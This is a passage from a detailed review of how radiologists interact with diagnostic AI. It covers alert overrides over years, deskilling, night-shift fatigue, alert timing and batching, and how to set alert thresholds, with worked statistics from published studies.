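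An immediate alert usually goes to the radiologist who has just made the decision and may be reluctant to reverse it. A later audit can give the scan to someone else. The Oxipit reviewer had no stake in the original report, and Safeguard Review used specialists the practices chose for their experience and performance. But an outside reviewer may know less about the patient, and people must have another conversation before the correction can affect care.

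The number of alerts limits when it is practical to show them. At the Dutch general hospital, the software would have raised about 12 disagreements a day, almost all of them irrelevant. If each one had interrupted radiologists before they signed, they would probably have learned to click through them, including the few that mattered. A separate reviewer could dismiss the same alerts from a list in seconds. In PRAIM, the software showed an alert on fewer than 1% of exams, which makes an interruption easier to justify.

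A hospital could use both, showing an immediate alert when the AI is very confident about an urgent finding, such as a brain haemorrhage, and leaving less certain or less urgent disagreements for a daily audit. The audit should also sample scans on which the AI and the radiologist both found nothing. The hospital would need to make someone responsible for every alert, since a recorded warning that nobody reviewed could count against the hospital or the radiologist in court.

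## How agreement with AI changes over months and years

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few reading sessions, so they can't show how radiologists treat a tool after years of use, when they may have learned its weaknesses or stopped checking it. The longest record comes from CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (January 2026), Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis analysed 117,063 of these scans from eight sites of a large academic health system. The reports were signed by 389 radiologists between May 2012 and August 2024.

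The sites introduced the AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detected an embolism, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed a bright orange alert, with a heat map marking the suspicious region on a preview image. Otherwise, the scan kept its place and got a grey indicator.

The researchers used language-processing software to extract the diagnosis from each report, then compared it with the AI result, which was available for 53,880 scans. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages, so they may be off by a few scans.

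| | Radiologist reported embolism | Radiologist reported none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 4,806 | 938 | 5,744 |
| **No alert** | 846 | 47,290 | 48,136 |

Radiologists overrode 16.3% of the alerts and 1.8% of the negative results, but the number of overrides was almost the same for both. The percentages differ mainly because eight times as many scans had no alert as had one, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. Even a radiologist who never looked at the AI output would agree with most negative results, since about nine in ten patients had no reported embolism.

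### Fewer overrides after the first year

In the first year, radiologists overrode about 30% of alerts. The rate dropped to 12 or 13% by year two and then stayed roughly level. Radiologists overrode 2 to 3% of negative results throughout. Emergency department scans showed the same pattern, and override rates didn't differ significantly between shifts or between weekdays and weekends.

Alert fatigue would have led radiologists to override more alerts, not fewer. But this was a weak test of it, because the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and the software flagged about one in nine, or roughly one embolism alert every two months.

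Override rates varied widely between radiologists, which the averages don't show. The researchers ranked radiologists each year by how often they overrode alerts. The rate at the 95th percentile fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The median fell steadily from about 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the rebound at the 95th percentile may reflect a period of too much deference to the AI, followed by more independent judgement.

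Small numbers could produce much of this pattern. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, an average of less than one alert each. A radiologist who gets two alerts and rejects one has an override rate of 50%. A radiologist with five alerts in a year and a 12% chance of overriding each one would override none in 53% of years, so a median of zero doesn't mean that half of the radiologists had stopped disagreeing. The data also end in August 2024, so the last point may be based on few scans.

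Experience made no clear difference to override rates in the hospital data. Less experienced readers in the mammography and aneurysm experiments were more likely to follow the AI, but those experiments measured how often readers followed wrong output, while the hospital data combine right and wrong output, so the results are compatible. Women overrode 11.6% of alerts and men 18.0%, but the evidence for this difference is modest (*p* = 0.037), and the researchers tested many characteristics.

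They also recorded how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over an alert before signing the report. The table divides 153 radiologists into four groups by hover rate.

| Average hover rate | Agreement with alerts |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

The researchers suggest that radiologists who rarely hover bypass the tool and rely on their own reading, while those who hover most examine its evidence and find reasons to reject it. They call moderate hovering a possible "sweet spot". That would be correct only if about 91% of the alerts were true, because a perfect reader would agree with every true alert and reject the rest. Disagreement could also cause the hovering, since a radiologist who sees no clot may hover to find out what the software marked.

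### A triage tool that worked as concurrent support

The software could move scans to the top of the queue, but it rarely did so in time to matter. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was already open. When an alert did come first, it typically arrived about nine minutes before the scan was opened.

The tool therefore worked almost entirely as concurrent support, and sometimes more like sequential reading. Radiologists usually began a draft as soon as they opened a scan, so many would have formed an opinion before they saw the AI's. The typical radiologist finalised the report about nine minutes after the alert.

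The times from order to diagnosis fit this account. For scans with a reported embolism, the average time rose from 3.23 hours before the AI to 3.61 hours with it, whereas successful triage should have shortened it. This time also includes the wait for the scan itself, so it is an imprecise measure of reading delays.

The timing data cover 148 radiologists with an average of 702 notifications each, or about 104,000 in total. That is 18 times the number of embolism alerts in the table above, so the count may include repeated notifications or notifications about other findings. The exact figure of 99.7% may therefore not apply to embolism alerts alone, though the mix would have to be very unusual for most of those alerts to have arrived early.

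Other embolism studies have had mixed results on speed. At a 2026 radiology meeting, Michelle Li of Yale University reported that AI triage had not improved turnaround time or length of stay, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* describes a 2023 study by Rothenberg and colleagues in which AI shortened the wait for scans with an embolism but didn't improve report turnaround or accuracy. Neither result shows how radiologists' responses to alerts change over several years.

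### Why radiologists might override fewer alerts

Assuming the alerts were equally good in both years, radiologists in the second year accepted about 18 of every 100 that they would have rejected in the first. If those 18 marked real embolisms, radiologists had learned to trust the software when it was right. If they were false, radiologists had become more prone to automation bias, and patients would get blood thinners for clots they didn't have.

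Radiologists who start out with the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found would reject some true alerts, and they could plausibly learn to accept more of them. To do so, they need to find out which alerts were true. Repeat scans rarely provide that feedback, because doctors often treat a reported embolism without ordering another scan. Only 3.8% of the patients whose first scan had AI support had another within 30 days.

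That feedback is also one-sided. Radiologists may hear about a true alert they rejected when the patient gets worse, but they will seldom hear about a false alert they accepted, because the patient gets treated and recovers from whatever caused the symptoms. Radiologists could therefore come to accept more alerts, even if many are false, and think they were learning from experience.

Automation bias could also develop without such feedback if radiologists simply check less as the tool becomes familiar. A decline in hover rates from year to year would be some evidence of this, but the published rates are averages for the whole period.

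Fear of lawsuits would discourage radiologists from overriding alerts but would not lead them to report more embolisms on unflagged scans, which matches the observed pattern. However, because the legal risk was there from the first day, liability explains a low override rate better than a falling one, unless radiologists became more aware of the risk or their hospital put more pressure on them to follow alerts.

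Changes to the interface could have had the same effect. During the study, the vendor integrated the tool more closely with the worklist and image viewer. If radiologists overlooked some alerts in the first year, their reports would count as overrides even though they never decided to reject the AI's findings. Making the alerts easier to see would then reduce overrides without changing how much they trusted the AI.

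The mix of radiologists also changed. Judging from the published totals, 80 of the 187 radiologists who worked with the AI hadn't signed any of these scans before it was introduced. Radiologists in the AI period were active for an average of 1.7 years, so many of those who rejected alerts in 2019 may have left by 2021. If their replacements were more comfortable with AI from the start, overrides would fall even if no individual radiologist's behavior changed. The yearly rankings don't follow the same people, so they can't rule this out.

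The addition of new sites is a less convincing explanation for the fall in overrides. The researchers count years from the first rollout in 2019, and three of the sites shown in their graph joined in 2020. If the override rate had stayed at 30% at the three original sites and been zero at the three new ones, a simple average of the six would still be 15%, so at least part of the fall probably happened at the original sites.

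### What the diagnosis rate can rule out

Radiologists reported an embolism on 10.11% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.25% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard error, is about −0.2 to +0.5 percentage points.

This makes a large and lasting increase in false diagnoses unlikely. At the upper end of the interval, radiologists would have reported five more embolisms per 1,000 scans, or about one for every 20 alerts. But the rate would stay the same if radiologists accepted some false alerts and missed a similar number of real embolisms that the AI hadn't flagged. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose from 56% to 75%, so the rate might have changed even without the AI.

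The diagnosis rate is more useful for testing why overrides fell. Let *f* be the share of scans that the software flags, *a* the override rate for alerts and *b* the override rate for negative results. Then

diagnosis rate = *f* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *f*) × *b*

If *f* is 10.7% and *b* is 1.8%, a fall in *a* from 30% to 12.5% raises the diagnosis rate from about 9.0% to 10.9%. If radiologists began to accept alerts they would previously have rejected, whether through learning, automation bias or fear of lawsuits, there should be about 19 more diagnoses per 1,000 scans in year two than in year one.

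Comparing 10.11% with 10.25% can't show whether this happened, because a dip in the first year and a later rise could average out. The researchers saw no shift in the monthly rates, but these varied between 7% and 14%, enough to hide a two-point change. Yearly rates would be much more precise.

A change in the software would show up differently in the data. Suppose radiologists accepted alerts on 9% of all scans in both years. The software would then have flagged 12.9% of scans when the override rate was 30%, and 10.3% when it was 12.5%. An update that removed false alerts on 2.6% of scans could therefore account for the entire fall in overrides, with no change in radiologists' decisions or the diagnosis rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues write that the tool's core functionality remained consistent, which makes a major change less likely but doesn't rule out smaller updates. The share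 of scans flagged in each year would help settle the question.

Mortality is even harder to interpret. The researchers describe it as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, more than chance alone would explain. The AI period included the COVID-19 pandemic and more emergency patients, so the data are weak evidence either that the AI did harm or that it didn't.

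In other settings, diagnosis rates can rise after AI is introduced. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compared the last four months of 2022, before a hospital introduced embolism software, with the same months of 2023. Among scans ordered for other reasons, the share with a detected embolism rose from 0.35% to 0.63%. Radiologists have more to gain from an alert when they aren't already looking for a clot.

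That hospital's software detected only 65.6% of the incidental embolisms on the scans it analysed, so radiologists evidently still found some without its help. But the increase is based on a few dozen cases, and we can't tell from two measurements a year apart whether radiologists came to depend on the tool more or less.

### Patients who came back for another scan

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also looked at the 1,375 patients who had a second scan within 30 days of their first with AI support. Radiologists and the AI had disagreed about very few of these patients. The published percentages and test statistics imply the following counts.

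| First scan | Patients who returned | Second scan: both found none | Second scan: both found embolism | Second scan: same disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported an embolism without an alert | 48 | 26 | 7 | 15 |
| Radiologist rejected an alert | 26 | 17 | 8 | 0 |

(On the one remaining scan, the radiologist reported an embolism and the AI didn't.)

A negative second scan is weak evidence against the first diagnosis, because treatment can clear a clot within weeks. Even when the radiologist and the AI had agreed on an embolism the first time, they agreed on one again in only 36.1% of repeat scans. The radiologist was therefore not necessarily wrong in the 26 patients whose embolism had gone by the second scan. The eight patients with an embolism after a rejected alert are also ambiguous, because the clot could have formed between the scans.

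The scans suggest that this software's false alerts seldom recur in the same patient. Radiologists did not reject a second alert in any of the 26 patients. If permanent features of the patients' anatomy had triggered the false alerts, some should have recurred. With so few patients, the true share with repeat false alerts could still be above 10%.

The follow-up scans don't show why overrides fell, because the results aren't broken down by year. Patients who return within a month are also unusual, and radiologists read their second scans with the same AI.

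### Who is right when they disagree

All the trends in this health system are changes in how often radiologists agreed with the AI. The study had no independent reference standard, so nobody knows how many of the overrides in any year were correct. Two studies that adjudicated disagreements about embolism show how much this could matter.

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, published in 2023, ran AI software on scans of 3,316 patients from 2018 to 2020 and compared the output with the radiologists' original reports. Two readers independently judged each disagreement, and a third settled any split. The AI missed 23 embolisms and had two false positives, while the radiologists missed 60 and had nine false positives. If we assume that the AI and the report were correct whenever they agreed, these counts show who was right in each kind of disagreement.

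Northwell, a US health system, examined cases where radiologists disagreed with the AI even though they had access to its output. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that radiologists there had to record in a separate field whether an embolism was present. The researchers checked this field against the results of language-processing software and reviewed discrepancies by hand, so that a misread report wouldn't count as an override. Thoracic radiologists then adjudicated the real disagreements, and DOTmed reports the results.

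| Disagreement | Radiologist right: batch study | Radiologist right: Northwell |
|---|---|---|
| AI found an embolism, radiologist didn't | 2 of 62 (3%) | 85.6% |
| Radiologist found an embolism, AI didn't | 23 of 32 (72%) | 89.8% |

Differences in the software and patients may explain part of this contrast, but some contrast would be expected anyway because a radiologist who overlooks a clot can correct the mistake after seeing an alert, and the case then never shows up as a disagreement. The remaining disagreements at Northwell are therefore mostly alerts that radiologists looked at and had grounds to reject. In the batch analysis, the software analyzed the scans retrospectively, so the disagreements still included simple oversights.

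The two patterns lead to opposite conclusions about the eight-site study. If 85.6% of the first-year overrides were correct, about 26 of every 100 alerts were false. By year two, radiologists overrode only 12 or 13 of every 100, so they would have accepted at least 13 false alerts unless the alerts had improved. If only 3% of the first-year overrides were correct, radiologists rejected real embolisms in about 29 of every 100 alerts, and most of the fall in overrides would be a large gain for patients.

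### Skill without the AI

Years of AI use could also make doctors worse at working without it, which is often called deskilling. Sánchez searched for direct evidence and found only one study, which was about colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

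Sánchez calls this an early signal. The study wasn't randomised, and seasonal variation, other trends or a different mix of patients could have contributed to the drop. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter, also urges caution. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors might instead have paid less attention during procedures without AI because they had got used to its help.

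*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
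|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group performed significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

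The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they largely ignored it, they would not have come to rely on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, improvement from roughly two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

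Detection without AI didn't decline in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, but Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about practice effects in that study. AI may even help beginners build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but they compared only six doctors.

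A similar loss is possible in radiology because both jobs depend on visual search. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the colonoscopy video when AI was on, just as the Dutch radiologists covered less of the breast. If a narrower search became a habit, it could persist when the software was off. But a colonoscopist must also steer the camera and expose folds of the bowel, so the size of any effect could be quite different in radiology.

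Like the Polish doctors, radiologists who use AI sometimes work without it. In the embolism study, about 9,000 scans from the AI period (14.4%) had no AI result available. Panels that didn't know the scan dates could reread a sample of these scans, along with similar ones from before 2019, to test whether radiologists had begun to miss more embolisms when the software gave no result.

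## Night shifts, late alerts and batches

The embolism software ran around the clock, but radiologists reading at night are often tired, have fewer colleagues to ask and see mainly emergency scans. Many are still in training. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) summarises surveys on children's imaging in which 38–43% of institutions left at least part of the after-hours period to trainees and 20–30% used teleradiology. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports a fourfold rise in on-call work between 2006 and 2020. Some hospitals have AI by day but don't show its output to night readers.

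Fatigue could raise or lower override rates. According to Aquino and colleagues, sleep loss slows thinking and makes people worse at taking in new information and considering alternatives. A tired radiologist might accept an alert to avoid the effort of checking it, or dismiss it to avoid the effort of reopening a decision. They might also stop searching sooner on a scan without an alert. On time pressure, a related strain, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which it made people rely more on automation and another in which they relied on it less.

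### Errors by hour and length of shift

Most research on night-time errors in radiology doesn't involve AI, but it suggests how well tired radiologists can check an AI's output. Aquino and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which radiologists looked for fractures on 20 X-rays after a nine-hour day shift and again after a nine-hour night shift. After the night shift, they were less accurate and took 35.9 seconds per X-ray instead of 24.8. They also took 14.9 seconds instead of 11.1 to first look at a fracture. A correct AI prompt could shorten the search for a tired reader, but someone searching this slowly is also less likely to find what the AI missed.

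Hospital records show much smaller differences. In a 2023 study that Aquino and colleagues cite, reviewers found major discrepancies in 0.13% of daytime and 0.14% of overnight reports on X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight. Hours worked may matter more than the time of day. In an analysis of 2.9 million examinations, errors occurred an average of nine hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours.

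Other studies found no night effect, or the opposite effect. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared 993 overnight reports by residents (trainee radiologists) in Nottingham with the consultants' reviews the next morning. Consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, and this rate did not vary significantly by hour (*p* = 0.37). Adding up the hourly counts gives 14.8% before 2 am and 14.1% afterwards. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* also found no significant difference between shifts, although its published *Correction* notes that residents made more errors at night.

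Workload doesn't clearly explain the differences, since two papers offer lighter workloads as a reason for opposite results. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, seniors corrected junior radiologists' emergency reports slightly less often at night than by day. The paper credits a lighter workload (20 reports an hour instead of 26) and compulsory rest before and after night shifts. *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, a study of 2,947 ankle X-rays, found more discrepancies outside routine hours and suggests a lighter workload may be why.

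In the Nottingham results, 45 of the 56 discrepancies that might have changed a patient's treatment were findings that the resident hadn't mentioned. This suggests that AI could help reduce omissions, since an accurate prompt is more likely to prevent one than to correct a finding the resident saw but misjudged.

### Overrides by day and by night

In the embolism study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the researchers broke down overrides by the time of the scan.

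| Time of scan | Scans | From the emergency department | Alerts overridden | Negative results overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day (7 am–3 pm) | 8,395 | 76.5% | 18.5% | 1.8% |
| Evening (3 pm–11 pm) | 27,193 | 67.6% | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Night (11 pm–7 am) | 18,292 | 83.2% | 15.4% | 1.7% |
| Weekday | 40,577 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Weekend | 13,303 | 78.3% | 17.0% | 1.8% |

Radiologists overrode slightly fewer alerts at night, but neither the differences between shifts (*p* = 0.123 for alerts) nor those between weekdays and weekends were significant. Taken alone, the 3.1-point gap between day and night has a 95% interval of roughly zero to six points. This is consistent with tired readers deferring somewhat more to the AI, but it makes a large rise in ignored alerts at night unlikely.

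The higher share of emergency scans at night can't explain the gap. Radiologists overrode 15.9% of alerts on emergency scans and 17.2% on other scans, so the higher share would lower the night rate by less than 0.1 points.

None of this shows whether radiologists were more or less accurate at night. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 alerts are false. The override rates in the table would fit any of these results:

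| | False alerts rejected | True alerts rejected | Total overrides | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 140 | 45 | 185 | 55 |
| Night, if radiologists judge alerts better | 145 | 9 | 154 | 14 |
| Night, if they judge alerts worse | 100 | 54 | 154 | 104 |

Opposite reactions could also cancel out. If fatigue made some radiologists defer more and others ignore more alerts, the average might hardly move.

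The negative results are similarly inconclusive. The difference between 1.8% and 1.7% is tiny, but its 95% interval extends to about half a percentage point fewer overrides at night. Radiologists could therefore have reported about a quarter fewer of the embolisms that the AI had missed at night without this comparison detecting the drop.

The time of the scan is also a poor guide to how tired the radiologist was. The average time from order to diagnosis was 3.7 hours, so a rested colleague may have signed the report on a 5 am scan. If a trainee wrongly rejected an alert overnight and the senior radiologist corrected the report before signing it, the case would count as agreement with the AI. A better test would repeat the fracture experiment with AI output, some of it wrong, and compare the same radiologists' unaided and assisted readings after day and night shifts.

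### AI and overnight trainee reports

At the university hospital in Poitiers, France, residents saw AI output on head CTs during the day and evening but not between midnight and 8:30 am. For night scans, a senior radiologist saw the output the next morning when reviewing the resident's report, so the tool served as a quality check after the initial read. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025) covers 682 head-injury scans, 164 of them from night shifts.

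The night scans included 21 with bleeding. Residents found 18 and reported one bleed that wasn't there. The AI found 19, including two of the three that residents missed, but issued six false alerts. Residents might have caught those two bleeds before the morning review if they had been prompted at 3 am.

The paper reports a combined sensitivity of 95.2% and specificity of 99.3% for residents and AI, or 20 bleeds found and one false positive. But the researchers calculated these figures from separate results and didn't observe residents using the AI at night. To achieve them, residents would have had to accept both alerts for bleeds they had missed and add no new false positives. Radiologists in the prostate experiment were much less selective, accepting only 27% of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer. If the Poitiers residents had accepted every alert, they would have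 reported at least six false bleeds.

The final reports show no sign of automation bias. The AI was wrong on 57 of the 682 scans. The final reports were wrong on three, where radiologists had overridden correct AI output, so by these counts they repeated none of the AI's errors. However, the experts who set the reference standard could see the existing reports, which may have biased them towards the radiologists' answers.

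AI might also speed up remote reading at night. *Real-World Impact of an AI-Driven Teleradiology Workflow for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a preprint, compares June 2020, before a teleradiology network introduced triage software for brain bleeds, with June 2021. Overnight, the average time from a scan's arrival in the archive to its assessment fell by 26 minutes, and so did the report turnaround time. This comparison included 131 scans before the change and 118 after.

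Triage probably caused only part of this improvement. Over the whole day, the average time to assessment fell by 13.7 minutes for all scans and by 31.4 minutes for scans with bleeding, though the second change wasn't statistically significant. Based on the reported prevalence and accuracy, the software would flag about 15% of scans. Even if each flagged scan were assessed 31 minutes sooner, that would lower the overall average by only about five minutes. The rest of the drop must come from scans without an alert, which triage doesn't move forward. Staffing, scan volume or pandemic conditions could have differed between the two Junes, or a negative result may have helped radiologists finish sooner.

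### Ten seconds to decide

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure directly, although in pathology rather than radiology. Twenty-eight experts, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

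The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a cut-off used in genetic testing, but the expert then moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight given to the AI (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
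| Average error on all images, without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error on all images, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Time pressure didn't make automation bias more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The evidence for larger errors is tentative because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +21 points, and Rosbach and colleagues present the result only descriptively. The evidence that time pressure increased the weight given to the AI is stronger (*p* = 0.017).

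Giving the AI more weight under time pressure may have been sensible, because the experts' own estimates were worse when they had to hurry. Their average error was lower with AI than without it under both conditions. Some of the 38 cases may also not be automation bias, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. The experiment had no second unaided round, so it is unclear how often experts would cross the 25% line without AI.

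Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. The experiment also didn't test sleep loss. It is indirect evidence that a hurried radiologist might rely more on the AI, and it doesn't show what happens late in a night shift.

### Alerts that arrive late

How an alert helps depends on when it arrives. Let *D* be the time from when a scan becomes available until the alert arrives, and *W* the time from that same starting point until a radiologist opens the scan. Let *L* be the time from opening the scan to signing the report.

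| Timing | When the alert arrives | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| *D* < *W* | Before the radiologist opens the scan | Change the reading order (triage) |
| *W* < *D* < *W* + *L* | During the read | Influence the search or the draft (concurrent support) |
| *D* > *W* + *L* | After the signature | Prompt a correction (post-read quality assurance) |

Suppose the software takes five minutes to analyze a scan. During a busy evening, when scans wait 20 minutes, its alerts arrive in time for triage. At 4 am, a radiologist with an empty worklist may open a scan after one minute and be halfway through it when the alert appears. If the report takes three minutes, the alert arrives after the radiologist has signed it. The tool's function can therefore change several times in one night without any change to its settings.

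In the embolism study, where nearly all alerts came after the scan was open, the typical radiologist took 14.7 minutes from draft to final report. Since the signature came about nine minutes after the alert, alerts probably tended to appear five or six minutes into the draft. Radiologists responded after a median of four minutes, so they still had some time to change the report. (These are medians across radiologists, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough picture.)

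When results are late, the absence of an alert may also mean either that the AI found nothing or that it hasn't finished. The embolism software's grey indicator lets radiologists tell the two apart if they look for it. A radiologist who doesn't look may be reassured by the lack of an alert before the AI has finished. Residents who work with AI by day and without it at night could make the same mistake out of habit.

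### Interruptions and batches

An alert about the scan on the screen adds to the radiologist's current task, while a pop-up about another patient interrupts it. Kim's essay *Attention Was All It Needed. Now It’s Taking Ours* (2026) cites an observational study in which radiologists were interrupted more than five times an hour. The interruptions lasted about two minutes each and took up 18% of their working time. Radiologists started nearly 40% of the interruptions themselves, so fewer software alerts would solve only part of the problem.

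Kim also distinguishes the ability to check an AI's output from the capacity to check it, which requires time and attention. An expert who could easily recognise a false alert may still accept it when the phone is ringing and the worklist is growing. At night, residents have to read scans, decide how to perform them, and discuss urgent cases with other doctors. Limited capacity is a plausible cause of automation bias, but Kim's essay includes no measurements of how interruptions affect overrides.

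To reduce interruptions, a hospital could batch its alerts by holding them and delivering them together at fixed times. This is separate from batch reading, in which a radiologist reads a series of similar scans, such as screening mammograms, in one sitting. A hospital can use either without the other.

If alerts arrive evenly and the system delivers them every *T* minutes, they wait an average of *T* ÷ 2 minutes. Hourly delivery therefore delays alerts by 30 minutes on average and by up to 60. The next table shows how many interruptions batching would prevent if alerts arrive at random times.

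| Delivery | Average added delay | Interruptions per hour with 1 alert an hour | Interruptions per hour with 6 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | 1 | 6 |
| Every 15 minutes | 7.5 min | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Every hour | 30 min | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Batching prevents few interruptions when alerts are rare, because most batches contain one alert or none. With six alerts an hour, it prevents about five interruptions, but someone still has to check all six alerts.

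A 30-minute delay is hard to justify for a brain bleed. It is longer than the 22 minutes that triage saved patients with embolisms during the busiest hours in Chicago. Many alerts would also arrive too late for triage. Suppose a radiologist opens each head CT 15 minutes after it becomes available and takes nine minutes to read it. With hourly delivery, a quarter of the alerts would arrive before the radiologist opens the scan, 15% during the read and 60% after the signature, when they would serve as quality assurance instead.

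The same delay matters much less for a possible lung nodule in a signed report, because the next step may be a follow-up scan weeks later. The Dutch general hospital would have had about 12 disagreements a day. Reviewing them once a day would add an average delay of 12 hours, which may be acceptable for nodules but not for a collapsed lung.

Batching could also change how people respond to alerts. At the VA's PPV of 21%, a single alert is usually false, but about 76% of six-alert batches would contain at least one true alert if errors were independent. A radiologist might be more willing to stop for a batch that probably contains something important. But a long list of mostly false alerts could make each one easier to dismiss, like the extra reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study.

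None of the studies described here compared immediate alerts with batched ones, so the case for batching relies on arithmetic and on indirect evidence about interruptions and drug alerts. A hospital could test batching by randomly assigning non-urgent alerts to immediate or daily review, then comparing how many true alerts reviewers reject in each group.

The evidence on batch reading is also indirect. Reading similar scans together protects radiologists from interruptions and from switching between tasks, but long sessions tire them. Aquino and colleagues describe a randomised study in which radiologists became less accurate during long reading sessions, and another in which the quality of residents' reports fell with the hours worked and improved after breaks. AI could make the end of a session riskier if it puts flagged scans first, because radiologists would be most tired when they reached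 the unflagged scans, including any with disease the AI had missed.

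## Safeguards: thresholds, displays, monitoring and legal duties

Most safeguards reduce one kind of error at the risk of increasing another. The table lists the main safeguards and shows whether researchers have tested them on radiologists.

| Safeguard | Error it should reduce | Error it may increase | Tested on radiologists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher alert threshold | Commission errors, alert fatigue | Omission errors | Yes, on chest X-rays |
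| Box or heatmap | Following wrong advice | Misses outside the marked region | Yes, with conflicting results |
| Deleting the AI result after the read | Commission errors | None shown, but it destroys data for monitoring | Yes, in one small experiment |
| Uncertainty label | Following unreliable results | Following errors labelled as reliable | Early results only |
| Warnings about AI errors | Automation bias | Automation neglect | Yes, with no measurable effect |
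| Practice on known AI errors | Automation bias | Automation neglect | Only proposed |
| Monitoring | Any error that shows up in the data | Commission errors, if radiologists fear being on record | Only proposed |

### Where to set the threshold

Transpara, the mammography program used in Córdoba, scores exams from 1 to 10, and roughly a tenth of screening exams get each score. In the studies reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Transpara's sensitivity was 83–92% at a threshold of 7 and 77–88% at a threshold of 9.

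Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, and sensitivity is in the middle of each range. Raising the threshold from 7 to 9 cuts the number of flagged exams from about 4,000 to 2,000. Nearly all of the removed alerts are false, but about three more cancers go unflagged.

The harm from those three misses depends on where the AI sits in the workflow. Suppose radiologists find 85% of the cancers that the AI marks, 50% of those it leaves unmarked and 80% of all cancers when they read without AI.

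| Use of the AI | What happens to the three cancers | Extra cancers missed | What the programme saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | Nobody reads the exams | 2.6 | 2,000 readings |
| Concurrent support | Radiologists read them without a prompt | 1.1 | False prompts on 2,000 exams |
| Post-read quality assurance | Radiologists read them without AI, and no alert follows | 0.6 | Nearly 2,000 reviews |

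Rule-out needs a low threshold because no radiologist can catch what the software misses. Quality assurance can use a much higher one. In this example, the programme saves more than 3,000 reviews for each cancer detection it loses, and PRAIM's safety net used an even higher threshold, alerting only on the most suspicious 1.5% of exams. Concurrent support needs a threshold between the two, because radiologists still read every exam but may search less carefully without a prompt. When triage only reorders the queue, a missed case waits longer but is still read, and too many false alerts keep urgent cases from being read sooner. A hospital that uses the same software in several ways needs a separate threshold for each.

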